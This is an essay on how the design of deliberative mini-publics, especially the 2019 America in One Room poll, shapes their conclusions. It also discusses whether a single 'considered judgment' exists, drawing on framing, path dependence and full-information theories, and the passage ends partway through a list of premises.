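# How the design of public deliberation affects the conclusions it reaches

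## Deliberative bodies and the conditions they work under

*The Consequences of Deliberative Minipublics* (Jacquet and van der Does, 2020) defines a mini-public as a forum for structured discussion among unorganized lay citizens that makes some claim to represent the public at large. The members learn about a public issue, discuss it and report a view. Organizers usually select them by lot, so that the group resembles the population it comes from. Mini-publics have worked on electoral systems, climate policy, genetic testing and transplants from animals to humans. Jacquet and van der Does counted an average of 1.7 publications a year on the consequences of mini-publics in the 1990s, and 14.1 a year between 2010 and 2018.

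The formats differ in size and in what the members produce. A citizens' jury has up to about two dozen members, who try to agree on recommendations. A citizens' assembly is larger and usually meets over several weekends. In a deliberative poll, a few hundred people answer the same private survey before and after being briefed, questioning experts and talking in small groups. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, devised the deliberative poll in 1988. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab reports in *What is Deliberative Polling* that over 150 such polls have been held so far, in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions.

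The way a mini-public's questions are written, its experts chosen and its participants grouped could change the conclusion the same people reach. Yet advocates say that the conclusions show what the public would think if it knew more and had talked the issue over. The possible effect of these choices is easiest to see in a single event.

### One poll from recruitment to final survey

America in One Room was a deliberative poll held in Dallas from 19 to 22 September 2019, shortly before the presidential primary season. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) describe its design in detail in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization*. Fishkin directed the Stanford center that supervised the event, and NORC, a survey research organization at the University of Chicago, recruited the participants.

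The organizers chose registered voters as the population, which excluded undocumented immigrants, although several of the proposals on the agenda concerned them. Many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances and brought these people's situation into the discussion. NORC drew a sample from its standing national panel and balanced it by age, gender, ethnicity, education, party and region. According to Participedia's *America in One Room* (2022), an entry in an online catalogue of public participation, 2,741 people in the group eligible to attend completed the first questionnaire. The 526 who went to Dallas came from those willing to take part. In a control group that neither received the briefing nor joined the discussions, 844 people completed both rounds of the survey.

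The organizers then chose five areas for the agenda: immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They relied largely on an earlier NORC survey of which issues the public wanted the presidential campaign to cover. Within those areas, they selected 47 specific proposals that candidates or other policymakers were already discussing. The public therefore had some say over the areas, but the organizers chose and worded the proposals, and participants could rate only those proposals.

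Every participant received a briefing booklet with arguments for and against each proposal, and watched short videos summarizing the booklet. Experts with opposing views and an advisory committee checked the material for balance, but someone still had to decide which arguments were strongest and which facts to put beside them. The organizers also left out the names of candidates and parties. One proposal, a government-funded bond for every newborn child, was a centerpiece of Senator Cory Booker's campaign for the Democratic nomination, but participants read about it without his name. Leaving out names is a reasonable way to get people to consider a policy on its merits, but it is also a choice about framing, meaning the presentation of an issue so that some considerations seem relevant and others do not.

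In Dallas, the organizers randomly assigned people to groups of about 13, who stayed together all weekend. Trained moderators tried to cover the arguments in the booklet, invited members to add others, and were told not to hint at their own views. The small-group discussions alternated with 90-minute plenary sessions, where panels of experts chosen by the organizers answered questions the groups had agreed on. Groups could also send questions to neutral fact checkers. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab adds, in *America in One Room*, that participants held town-hall discussions with presidential candidates.

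Just before leaving on Sunday, 523 participants filled in the questionnaire again, rating each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor). They answered privately, and the moderators never called for a show of hands during the weekend. The organizers had chosen the scale and the secrecy, and they later chose to combine the answers as average ratings and as percentages in favor.

Some of the changes were large. According to Participedia, the average rating of the newborn bond fell from 5.08 before the event to 2.46 after it. Fishkin and colleagues report that support for it among Democrats fell from 62% to 21%. The average rating for rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, rose from 5.72 to 7.38. Opinion in the control group hardly moved over the same period, so news during those weeks probably does not explain the changes. The comparison is imperfect because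 the people in Dallas had all agreed to spend a weekend on politics, while the control group had not had to make that commitment.

The deliberative conditions of an event are the organizers' choices of question, agenda, briefing materials, witnesses, moderation, group composition and voting rule. America in One Room, a deliberative poll, had no voting rule in the usual sense because its participants never voted on anything together, as members of a citizens' assembly do.

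### How a citizens' assembly differs from a poll

A deliberative poll only measures opinion, whereas the members of a citizens' assembly write recommendations. British Columbia held the first citizens' assembly in 2004 and asked about 160 people to assess and redesign the province's electoral system. Lindell (2023), in *Internal dynamics at work*, notes that the organizers balanced the selection by gender, geography and age but not by ethnicity, and that they later appointed indigenous members to correct the result. The assembly became a model for later ones, although the province did not change its electoral system.

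Members of an assembly that makes recommendations have to settle on a text, so someone must decide who drafts it, whether the members seek consensus or vote, and how large a majority is enough. Fishkin and colleagues see the lack of any such step as an advantage of the poll. Participants who answer a confidential questionnaire are under less pressure to go along with the people around them, and any agreement among them still appears in the data.

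Members of an assembly can propose an option that nobody had in mind at the start, and Lindell points out that in some assemblies they can also call further experts and ask for more evidence. This gives them some of the organizers' control over the conditions. Participants in a poll have less control. They choose the questions for the experts, but the organizers fix the proposals and the wording before anyone arrives.

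### Considered judgment and current opinion

Current opinion is what people say when a pollster asks them today. Considered judgment is the view that a person or a public holds, or would hold, after adequate information and discussion. The usual explanation for the gap is rational ignorance. One voter among millions has almost no effect on the outcome, and so has little reason to read about trade agreements. In a group of 13, each person's view counts for more, and members can easily consult the booklet and the experts.

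The words "holds, or would hold" cover both actual and hypothetical views. Questionnaires recorded the views that the 523 people in Dallas held on the Sunday. Most other American voters had not read the booklet or met the experts, so a statement about their considered judgment describes what they would think under conditions they never experienced. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab makes such a statement when it says that the changes of opinion in a deliberative poll represent the conclusions the public would reach if it had the chance to become better informed and more engaged. Random selection supports the inference from the participants to the public, but it does not settle what the word "adequate" in the definition requires, which is the subject of much of the disagreement about mini-publics.

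Someone may study an issue for a weekend and reach a considered judgment that matches their earlier opinion, but with a better understanding of why they hold it. Lindell therefore argues that opinion change can never in itself measure the quality of deliberation, and that researchers should ask whether people gained knowledge and faced perspectives other than their own.

Some researchers propose that AI systems follow people's considered judgment instead of their current opinion, which is why AI developers are interested in the difference between the two. Since most people have never formed a considered judgment on most issues, some of these proposals use simulated deliberation to estimate what it would be.

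### Design sensitivity

It helps to have some notation. Write the reported result of a mini-public as

J(P, X, d)

where P is the population, X is the issue and d is the full set of deliberative conditions. For America in One Room, P is the registered voters of the United States, X might be the minimum wage, and d includes the wording of the proposal, the booklet, the experts, the moderators and the make-up of the groups. J can be an average rating, a percentage in favor or the text of a recommendation. Two events with exactly the same d would still give slightly different results, because different people would turn up and the conversations would take different turns. J therefore stands for the result one would expect on average over many repetitions, and a single event gives only an estimate of it.

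Design sensitivity is the amount by which J changes when only d changes. For two sets of conditions, d₁ and d₂, it is

J(P, X, d₂) − J(P, X, d₁)

When J is a text, subtraction makes no sense, and one has to ask whether the recommendations differ in substance.

People easily confuse design sensitivity with opinion change. If O(P, X) is the current opinion of the population, the opinion change under conditions d₁ is

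J(P, X, d₁) − O(P, X)

Opinions can change a lot even when design sensitivity is zero. The rating of the newborn bond fell by 2.6 points. Any competent booklet and balanced panel might have produced that fall, because people had not thought about the cost, or a different choice of experts might have halved it. We can't tell which is true from the before-and-after figures alone.

Large effects can also cancel out and leave the average unchanged. A proposal might have an average rating of 5.0 both before and after deliberation because the booklet raised it by 1.5 points and a persuasive witness lowered it by 1.5. Organizers who had invited a less persuasive witness would have reported an average close to 6.5. Averages can hide opposite movements among people too. On a proposal to send aid to Central America, the average among Republicans in Dallas rose from 3.77 to 4.73, while the average among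 Democrats fell from 7.45 to 7.19, a drop too small to rule out chance. Readers can see those movements because Fishkin and colleagues report the parties separately. Nobody can separate the effects of the booklet and the witnesses in this way when every participant had the same ones.

Comparing participants with a control group that attends no event measures the effect of the whole weekend, but it cannot separate the effects of individual conditions. Learning how design affects conclusions requires comparing two versions of the design. Fishkin and colleagues mention earlier deliberative polls that allowed such a comparison, in which people who received only the information, without the discussion, changed their opinions little or not at all.

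Whether a modest design sensitivity changes a conclusion also depends on how close the result is to the middle of the scale. In Dallas, the average rating for a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour fell from 6.04 to 4.57, moving from the favorable half of the scale to the unfavorable half. A different design that added half a point would have brought it back above the middle. The newborn bond, rated 2.46 the same weekend, would still have been well below the middle with an extra half point.

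### Common and group-level conditions

The participants in Dallas formed some 40 groups of about 13 people. Every group had the same booklet, list of proposals and panels of experts, and every moderator had the same instructions. These were common conditions, which all groups in an event share. Other conditions varied from group to group, above all the mix of people and the moderator.

Researchers can study a group-level condition by comparing groups that differ in it. Lindell describes a Finnish study that did this with citizens discussing immigration, and found that the presence of an immigrant in a group affected the other members' opinions. Opinion became more polarized in an anti-immigrant direction, and the researchers identified the small number of immigrants in the groups as one important reason.

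Common conditions are out of reach of this method, and a little algebra makes the reason plain. Suppose that the effects simply add up, and write the final average of group g as

y_g = b + c + h_g + e_g

Here b is the opinion that people arrived with (about the same in every group, thanks to random assignment), c is the effect of the common conditions, h_g is the effect of the conditions particular to the group, and e_g is chance. Now subtract the result of group 2 from that of group 1:

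y₁ − y₂ = (h₁ − h₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

An effect shared by every group cancels out when the groups are compared. If a slanted booklet moved every group by two points, the differences between the groups would not change. Agreement among 40 groups is therefore weak evidence that their conclusion does not depend on the conditions they worked under. The groups may agree because the arguments all point one way, or because they all read the same booklet.

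The number of groups also limits what the study can detect. People who spend a weekend together influence one another, so for questions about group-level conditions, the 523 participants in Dallas are closer to 40 independent observations than to 523. Only a fairly strong effect would be distinguishable from chance.

The organizers decide which conditions are common to all groups. They could write two briefing booklets, each accepted as balanced by the advisory committee, and give each one to a random half of the groups. The briefing would then vary between groups, and comparing the two halves would show its effect. The expert panels are harder to vary because all the groups hear them in the same hall. Organizers would have to hold separate plenary sessions with different witnesses or run the whole event twice.

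## The view that good conditions reveal a judgment

James Fishkin, Robert Luskin of the University of Texas at Austin and their colleagues give the most developed argument for trusting the conclusions of a well-run mini-public. They argue that people often hold opinions about a policy that do not fit their own values, because they know little about what the policy would do or have heard only one side. Balanced information and moderated discussion with a varied group should bring their opinions closer to their values. For example, a voter whose main concern is the income of poor workers might favor a federal minimum wage of $15 until someone from a low-wage county tells her that employers there could not pay it, and then prefer a wage that varies by region. If what she heard is true, her new opinion serves the same values better.

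On this view, a good design changes participants' opinions, but the direction of the change depends on their values and the facts rather than the design. Other organizers who design a deliberation equally well should therefore see opinions shift in the same direction.

### The full-consideration attitude

Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, turn the argument into a small model. They place a person's attitude to a policy, A, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral. The full-consideration attitude, A\*, is the attitude the same person would hold with unlimited information and unlimited reflection. The closeness of the two is the attitude's "appropriateness":

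appropriateness = 1 − |A − A\*|

The bars stand for the distance between A and A\*, regardless of which is larger. Appropriateness is 1 when the person already holds the full-consideration attitude, and 0 when A and A\* are at opposite ends of the scale.

If A\* is 0.7 and deliberation moves a person's attitude from 0.4 to 0.6, the distance to A\* shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, so appropriateness rises from 0.7 to 0.9. If she had overshot to 0.9, appropriateness would still have risen slightly, to 0.8. But if her A\* is 0.3, the same move from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers appropriateness from 0.9 to 0.7. An upward move raises appropriateness only if A\* lies above the midpoint between the old attitude and the new one, which here is 0.5. The questionnaires record the move but don't measure A\*.

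Luskin and colleagues take it as an axiom that A\* is the attitude most closely aligned with the person's values and interests, so by definition, full information and reflection would lead people to attitudes that suit them. The empirical claim is only that a few days of balanced briefing and discussion move people in that direction. The model also gives each person a single A\*, which critics who believe in path dependence (that the end point depends on the route taken) would not accept.

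Appropriateness concerns only where an attitude lies on the scale. If A\* is 0.7 for two people, and one arrives at 0.7 after a month of study and the other by guessing, their attitudes are equally appropriate. Luskin and colleagues treat the number, accuracy and balance of the beliefs behind an attitude as separate quantities.

For a group, they compare the average and spread of people's attitudes with the average and spread of their full-consideration attitudes. Comparing only the averages can be misleading. Imagine two people who both start at 0.6, one with an A\* of 0.8 and the other with an A\* of 0.2. If both move to 0.5, the group's average now equals its average A\*. Yet the first person is further from her A\* than before, the second is closer by the same amount, and their average appropriateness is still 0.7. They also agree completely, although their attitudes would be far apart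 on full consideration.

### Social dynamics and weighing the merits

Luskin and colleagues describe two ways in which discussion can change attitudes, one of which they call social dynamics. People seek approval and avoid disagreement, and some members speak less confidently or get less attention than others. Whether or not the arguments are good, these pressures should make the members' attitudes more alike, push the group toward whichever extreme it already leaned to, and pull it toward the views of its more advantaged members, such as men and people with more education or money.

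The other mechanism is weighing the merits, which means considering the arguments and evidence with an open mind. Participants take in new information that is more often accurate, and more often unwelcome, than what they would hear in everyday conversation. They also come to understand better how a policy would help or harm what they care about. Luskin and colleagues expect this to move A toward A\*. Most discussions involve both mechanisms, and a design is better the more it promotes weighing the merits and limits the social pressures.

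Fishkin and colleagues draw on the work of the psychologist Ziva Kunda to explain why partisans would weigh arguments fairly. Kunda distinguished between reasoning to reach a conclusion one already wants and reasoning to reach an accurate one. She found that people aim more for accuracy when they expect to justify their judgments to others or think those judgments will have consequences. In a deliberative poll, people have to give reasons to strangers who disagree with them, and they work together on questions for the experts. Partisans who arrive having heard mostly one side should then move toward the other. Fishkin and colleagues argue that just mailing them the booklet might have the opposite effect, because strong partisans sometimes harden their views when they read contrary facts alone.

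The theory does not predict a direction of change for every group. Luskin and colleagues reason that partisan news and like-minded friends have pushed some people's attitudes toward the extremes, while inattention has kept other people's near the middle. Weighing the merits should partly reverse either effect, so a group may become more moderate as it corrects earlier one-sidedness or more extreme as it corrects earlier indifference. Because either change fits the theory, a single event is unlikely to refute it. Strong and regular conformity across many groups would count against it, but Luskin and colleagues found none in 21 deliberative polls.

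However, the absence of conformity is evidence about pressures inside the groups, and much weaker evidence about conditions all the groups shared, such as the booklet. A slanted booklet would push groups further in the direction they already leaned on some issues and in the opposite direction on others, so these shifts could cancel out when averaged over many issues.

### America in One Room as the showcase

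The 2019 Dallas event is the best-known case for this view because its design made conformity unlikely and its participants still changed their minds a great deal. Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of its 47 proposals as extremely polarized. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats had started at one end of the 0-to-10 scale and at least 15% of Republicans at the other, and most members of each party who took a position were on their party's side of the scale.

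On 22 of the 26 proposals the parties' average ratings moved closer together. Fishkin and colleagues count 19 of these as statistically significant, including one on which the gap shrank only slightly but both parties ended up in favor. Some of the average ratings they report are these:

| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 |
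| Continue DACA, which protects people brought to the country illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87 → 1.84 | 7.52 → 5.72 |
| Enroll everyone in a more generous Medicare | 7.39 → 6.41 | 3.48 → 3.04 |
| Cut the corporate tax rate from 21% to 15% | 2.50 → 1.57 | 5.77 → 3.45 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.94 | 3.5 → 2.96 |

Republicans moved most on immigration. The share who wanted undocumented immigrants to return home before applying for legal residence fell from 79% to 40%. Democrats moved most on expensive economic programs. They worried about the national debt and, in the case of the minimum wage, about local differences. The gap between the parties grew slightly on the Green New Deal, contrary to the general pattern.

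People who had started at 0 or 10 moved inward on all 26 proposals. This is less impressive given that they could not move outward, and some would have given a milder answer the second time even without the trip to Dallas. The control group accounts for this, because its members with extreme opinions had the same room to move. Fishkin and colleagues found that the two opposed camps came significantly closer together in Dallas than in the control group on all 26 proposals.

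Participants also came to like their opponents more. On a "feeling thermometer," where higher numbers mean warmer feelings, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' average rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. Ratings in the control group changed by less than a point. The warmer feelings are about as consistent with social dynamics as with weighing the merits. Defenders can reasonably say that people listen better to those they do not despise, but people may also agree with others because they like them.

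### Statistical estimates of informed opinion

Political scientists have also tried to estimate informed opinion without bringing anyone together. Scott Althaus's book *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* places this work in a tradition that equates people's interests with their informed preferences. It cites the political theorist Jane Mansbridge, who defined interests as the preferences people would have with perfect information. Her definition includes what people would know after living with the results of each choice, which no briefing could supply.

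Larry Bartels carried out a leading study of this kind, *Uninformed votes* (1996), on the American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. His method compares people who share characteristics such as age, income, religion and region but differ in how much they know about politics. In simplified form, the probability that a person votes for a given party is

Pr(vote) = Φ(I·xb + (1 − I)·xc)

Here x is the person's characteristics and I is their level of information, from 0 to 1. The weights b describe how these characteristics relate to the votes of fully informed people, and the weights c do the same for completely uninformed people. The function Φ turns the resulting score into a probability. After estimating b and c from the surveys, the researcher sets I to 1 for everyone and calculates how each person would supposedly have voted if fully informed.

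Bartels found that individual voters' actual probabilities differed from these informed ones by about ten percentage points on average. Many of the differences canceled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost two points better. In The Wilson Quarterly's *The Irrational Electorate*, Bartels writes that actual choices fell about halfway between fully informed voting and flipping a coin.

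Althaus applied the same approach to opinions on policy and found that the simulated informed public was further left on some issues and further right on others. The political scientist Robert Erikson was not persuaded. In a passage quoted in an economist's blog post, *Erikson, Althaus, and Why I'm Grateful to be in Econ*, he points out that Althaus's informed public supports free markets more and government services less, yet also supports taxation more.

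That combination isn't absurd, and the Dallas results slightly resemble it. Participants there became less supportive of a government bond for newborns and free college tuition, but also of cutting the corporate tax rate. However, they became more supportive of larger health insurance subsidies, which does not fit. The surveys Althaus used were also decades older and asked different questions, so the resemblance is weak support for either method.

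The main problem with the statistical estimates is that they compare different people. Someone who follows politics closely probably differs from a neighbor of the same age, income and religion in personality, values and attachment to a party. The equation counts the effects of all those differences as effects of information. A deliberative poll avoids this problem by questioning the same people twice, but somebody has to select the information it gives them. Neither method observes A\* directly. Luskin and colleagues accept that A\* is never known and that even estimating it is tricky, but they say their theory need only assume that it exists.

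### What the indirect signs can show

If nobody can observe A\*, the claim that participants moved toward it has to rest on indirect evidence, most commonly a gain in knowledge. According to the organizers' summary on Participedia, participants in the Dallas event answered seven factual questions before and after it, on matters such as the number of undocumented immigrants and the tax rate on capital gains. The average share of correct answers rose from 46% to 60%, or about one more correct answer per person. The control group gained one percentage point.

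The gain shows that people learned something and that the event was probably the cause. It counts against the idea that they merely copied their neighbors. It does not show that the learning caused their changes of opinion, or that those changes were toward A\*. If a booklet gave six true facts in favor of a policy and two against, when its writer could have found six good ones on each side, its readers would do better on a quiz about those facts, but they might all change their opinions in the wrong direction. The organizers drew the quiz questions from the topics discussed in Dallas, so a high score would not reveal what the booklet had left out.

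The direction of the changes makes a simple partisan slant unlikely, because proposals from the left lost support among Democrats and proposals from the right lost support among Republicans. A tilt toward the center is still possible. According to the summary, the most polarizing proposals generally lost support while several centrist ones gained it. For example, support for extending a tax credit for low-paid workers to more of the middle class rose from 73% to 81%. Compromises may win support because they are better policies, or because people who have spent a weekend talking politely with their opponents find compromises easier to support.

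On some subjects, nearly all the movement went one way. Opinion on all five of the polarized immigration proposals became more sympathetic to immigrants, which Fishkin and colleagues mention alongside their efforts to balance the material. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, a later paper from the same line of research, describes a 2021 online deliberative poll on climate and energy with 962 participants and a control group of 661. Opinions changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, almost always toward doing more about climate change. But Democrats became more favorable to new nuclear plants, and most Republicans remained wary of a 2050 deadline for ending the use of oil and natural gas. One would expect a large one-way shift if the evidence favored one side and the public had not known it, but also if the briefing was slanted.

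Researchers can also ask whether the new opinions last. Fishkin and colleagues report that some effects of the Dallas weekend faded, but differences in voting intention between participants and the control group were still large more than a year later. An opinion that lasts that long is less likely to have come from the mood in the room. Fading is harder to interpret, because participants may have shaken off the group's influence or simply forgotten what they learned.

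### Examining the good conditions

Fishkin's side accepts that the organizers' word is not enough to show that the conditions are good. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes the results of a deliberative poll as what the whole public would think under "stipulated good conditions," and adds that the claim about good conditions "must be continually interrogated, both conceptually and empirically." It points to experiments that separate the parts of a deliberative poll and measure the effect of each.

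This is a good reply, but it changes what a single poll can establish. Inferring the public's full-consideration attitude from a poll takes two steps. Random selection supports the first step, from the participants to J(P, X, d). The second step, from J to the average A\*, depends on d being good enough, and a larger or more representative sample does not strengthen it.

Even careful plans need to be checked against what happened. Stanford News reports that the organizers in Dallas discovered a shortage of moderators the day before the event and asked Stanford undergraduates, who had come to help as part of a three-week course, to lead groups. Over 90% of participants later disagreed strongly with the statement that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. This is evidence against open steering, but participants would find it hard to notice a moderator who spent longer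 on one argument than another. Comparing the students' groups with the others would be a better test.

The view makes a prediction that researchers can test without observing A\*. Suppose they randomly divide a sample in half and give each half a different design that meets the organizers' standards. One half's average moves from 0.5 to 0.6, and the other's moves from 0.5 to 0.4. Because the division is random, the average A\* should be about the same in both halves. The upward move is closer to the average A\* only if that average is above 0.55, and the downward move is closer only if it is below 0.45. Both can't be true, so at least one of the designs has moved its half away from the average A\*.

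## The view that conditions help make the judgment

When two careful designs move similar people in opposite directions, anyone who believes in a single full-consideration attitude has to conclude that at least one design failed. Critics of that belief think the participants may have had no settled judgment for either design to reveal, and that the order of the speakers, the choice of witnesses and the framing of the issue may have helped create the judgment they left with. These critics can accept that participants learn things and that their new opinions are sincere.

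### Path dependence in conversation

In *Innovating Democracy* (2008), quoted in a 2012 post on a blog about choosing officials by lot, *Problems with Deliberative and Allotted Decision-Making*, the political theorist Robert Goodin gives a simple example of how this could happen. A dozen people sit around a table and have to decide whether a statement is true or false. Each has some private information and gives everyone else's view the same weight as her own. They answer in turn, clockwise. The first person says "false," and so does the second, whose own information points the same way. The third person's information points to "true," but he has heard two people say "false," so he says "false" as well. The fourth has heard three people say "false" and agrees regardless of her own information, as does everyone after her. If they had gone counterclockwise, and the first two people in that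 direction had information pointing to "true," the same twelve people would all have said "true." The speaking order changes people's opinions here, whereas in a voting cycle the order of votes can decide the result without changing anyone's preferences.

Goodin compares such a conversation to a Polya urn, a standard model in probability. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats the process. The chance of drawing red is 1/2 at first, 2/3 after one red draw, and 3/4 after two red draws in a row. When the urn holds 100 balls, every number of red balls from 1 to 99 is equally likely, so there is a 38% chance that one color has more than 80. Tossing a fair coin 98 times would almost never give such a lopsided result, because earlier tosses do not affect later ones.

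Goodin lists four features of path-dependent processes: nobody can predict the outcome at the start, changing course gets harder as the process goes on, early accidents do not cancel out, and the process may settle on a result worse than another it could have reached. Path dependence complicates the notation J(P, X, d), which stood for the average result over many repetitions of an event. If conversations behave like the urn, the average may describe hardly any actual events, just as the average urn is half red although most urns are not.

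Goodin accepts that an urn starting with 99 red balls and one black ball will stay almost entirely red whatever happens on the early draws. Early draws also matter less when the urn starts with more balls, even if the colors are equal. If it starts with ten of each color, the share of red after very many draws has a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of 11 percentage points, compared with 29 points if it starts with one of each. People who arrive knowing a good deal, or who read a thorough booklet before anyone speaks, should therefore be less affected by who speaks first.

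According to the blog post, Goodin attributed the differences among three deliberative polls on energy in Texas to path dependence in their small groups. That explanation is doubtful, because a poll averages over many groups, each with its own speaking order. If 40 groups behaved like 40 separate urns, their results would range from nearly 0% to nearly 100% red, yet the average of all 40 would fall between 41% and 59% about 19 times in 20. Path dependence in small groups should mainly produce large differences between groups in the same poll. It should also make the members of each group more alike, but Luskin and colleagues found no regular pattern of that kind in 21 polls.

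An assembly whose members mostly deliberate together in one room lacks this protection. A poll whose participants all hear the same experts in the same order also lacks it, although a Finnish experiment that varied the order of expert hearings found no systematic effect on opinions.

Goodin's twelve people also make a mistake, because they treat the answers from the third speaker on as new information when they add none. Suppose the private information points to "true" for eight of the twelve. If they had all explained what they knew before anyone announced an answer, they would have counted eight against four and agreed on "true", whichever direction they spoke in. The blog post recommends the more drastic remedy of letting members question competing advocates and then vote without making speeches of their own. That would stop members copying one another, though the advocates would still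 have to speak in some order.

The statement in the example is either true or false, so the example shows only that people can discuss a question and still miss the correct answer. To show that there is sometimes no single considered judgment to find, we need cases in which people avoid such mistakes and still reach different conclusions.

### Manipulation and framing

The organizers of a public deliberation choose its readings and witnesses. Tucker (2008), in *Pre‐emptive Democracy*, argues that they can use those choices to manipulate both the participants' views and the result. He uses the term "oligarchic tendencies" for cases where an interested minority controls a deliberation to bring the majority's preferences into line with its own. His case studies are consensus conferences in Denmark, France and the United States.

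Tucker finds the same tendency in the theory. In his account, supporters of deliberation hold that a majority vote is truly democratic only when it reflects the common good, and they blame ignorance, the media or inequality when it does not. Someone must then educate the participants before real deliberation can begin, and the educators also decide what the common good is. By this reasoning, supporters can treat any vote they dislike as evidence that the participants needed more education.

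This is unfair to Fishkin and colleagues, who do not claim to know in advance what the public would conclude. But they do have to judge whether the conditions were good, and people find it easier to see a slant in a booklet when they dislike the result. To prove manipulation in a particular case, Tucker would need to show not only that the organizers had the opportunity, but also that they wanted a certain outcome and that their choice of readings or witnesses produced it.

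Barisione (2012) argues in *Framing a Deliberation. Deliberative Democracy and the Challenge of Framing Processes* that a frame can determine the outcome of a deliberation even when the procedure has no formal flaw, no participant notices the frame and no organizer means to favor a side.

His main example is Tomorrow's Europe, a deliberative poll that brought 367 people from 27 countries to Brussels in 2007. Opposition to raising the retirement age fell from 66% before the event to 42% afterwards, the largest change on any of the dozens of questions. The briefing on pensions gave four approaches equal space and listed the arguments for and against in two columns. But it opened by presenting Europe's aging population as a challenge with serious implications for the economy. The only two facts in its facts column were the shrinking share of people of working age and the aging of the population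 as a whole. Of its 18 arguments, only the last four raised matters such as fairness, physically demanding work and poverty in old age.

A reader could therefore find a counterargument to every proposal and still think of pensions mainly as a cost. Barisione distinguishes counterarguments from counterframes. If one witness says that a later retirement age would save money and another says that it would save very little, they disagree within the same frame. A third witness who says that bricklayers cannot work until 67 offers a counterframe, by asking the participants to think about something other than cost.

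Even the number of options was a choice of this kind. The briefing grouped higher birth rates, immigration and mobility within the European Union into one "demographic" approach. Barisione points out that the organizers could have given these more prominence by presenting them as two or three separate approaches. It is hard to say which grouping would have been neutral. The people making these choices also did not represent a cross-section of opinion. A think tank committed to European integration drafted the briefing and coordinated the event, and the organizers consulted members of only four of the eight groups in the European Parliament. In *Framing and power in public deliberation with climate change*, an article on the role of practitioners, Blue and Dale (2016) likewise argue that the power of framing lies in deciding which viewpoints, alternatives and solutions to admit.

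Barisione's reading of the briefing shows that it had a frame, but he accepts that it does not show that the frame changed anyone's views. Participants may have changed their minds because a later retirement age is a sensible response to an aging population, and he writes that only a specially designed experiment could separate that explanation from a framing effect. He still concludes that the event seriously violated the conditions under which the better argument would win. That conclusion concerns the quality of the event and does not establish how much of the 24-point fall the frame caused.

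In *Deliberative Procedures as Social Technology*, Anicker (2023) takes an idea from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann that could explain how an early frame lasts through a whole weekend. People in a formal procedure cannot take back what they have said, and can reinterpret it only within narrow limits. They also interpret the questions still open in light of what they have settled. Anicker suggests that participants may thereby gradually commit themselves to opinions that were unsteady, or did not exist, before the event. If he is right, there may be no answer to the question of which opinion a participant "really" held at the start.

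### What a fully informed person would want

A defender of the full-consideration attitude, A\*, could reply that these are weaknesses of real events, and that someone with unlimited information and time for reflection would overcome them. Philosophers have debated a similar idea in full-information theories of a person's good. Norlin (1995) summarizes these theories as roughly equating a person's good with whatever she would choose for herself if she fully grasped, in intellect and imagination, her situation and the lives open to her. Luskin and colleagues apply much the same idea to policy attitudes.

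*Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995) explains the attraction with simple cases. A thirsty man wants to drink from a glass until he learns that it contains poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged loses the desire on learning that the man is the defense attorney, not the accused. In both cases the new desire seems better than the old one, and the information seems to be the reason.

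Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, considers harder choices, such as between a religious and a secular life, or between the arts and business. Whichever a person chooses, she will come to value some of what that life contains. To compare the two with full understanding, she would have to appreciate each as someone living it does, and gaining that appreciation could change the person making the comparison. David Sobel, another critic of full-information theories, points out that some lives can be fully known from the inside only by people ignorant of the alternatives. No one could experience all the lives at once, and if someone experienced them one after another, the order might change her verdict.

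Rosati also doubts that the fully informed self has any authority over the actual person. According to Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, a thesis written partly in reply, Rosati objects that full-information theories identify a person with her current motives and so cannot properly address what kind of person to be, since her ideals may conflict with those motives. Beaulieu answers that a person's ideals are part of what motivates her. This seems right, but someone with conflicting ideals would still have to choose between them, and more information might not settle the choice.

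These arguments concern whole lives, and they apply to some policy questions more than others. A weekend spent deliberating about the corporate tax rate is unlikely to change anyone fundamentally. The arguments have more force on subjects such as assisted dying or obligations to future generations, where deliberation may change what people care about as well as what they believe.

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, extends the worry to any theory that defines what is valuable for a person as whatever she would value after an ideal process of reflection. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist has to decide whether her ideal process includes reading it. She may regard the book as brainwashing before she reads it, but afterwards she would think it had given her an insight. She can't decide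 by asking which process leads to the correct values, because the theory defines the correct values as whatever the ideal process produces.

Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a process of reflection. The first is to look for a process that is best whatever the person's present attitudes. Full information is the obvious candidate, but he thinks people might learn all the same things in a different order and end up with different values. The second is to let the person's present attitudes decide, but those attitudes may conflict, and she may be wrong about which kind of reflection to trust. The third is to rely on the attitudes she would have after reflecting well, but then she already needs to know what reflecting well involves. Approval from people who have gone through a process does not help much because, as Carlsmith points out, brainwashing could produce the same approval.

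That last point weakens a common type of evidence for mini-publics. Participants usually evaluate an event at its end, when it may already have influenced their idea of a fair discussion. Their answers can still reveal open bullying or an obviously biased moderator.

### The argument in premises

The case against a single considered judgment starts with a definition. A set of conditions is adequate if it meets the usual standards for a good mini-public, such as accurate information, balanced arguments and an equal chance to speak.

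1. A population has a single considered judgment on an issue only if all adequate conditions would lead it to roughly the same conclusion, or if one adequate set of conditions has a better claim than the rest to be followed.
2. On many issues, different adequate conditions would lead the same population to different conclusions.
3. On those issues, neither the facts nor the participants' own values give one adequate set of conditions a better claim than the rest.
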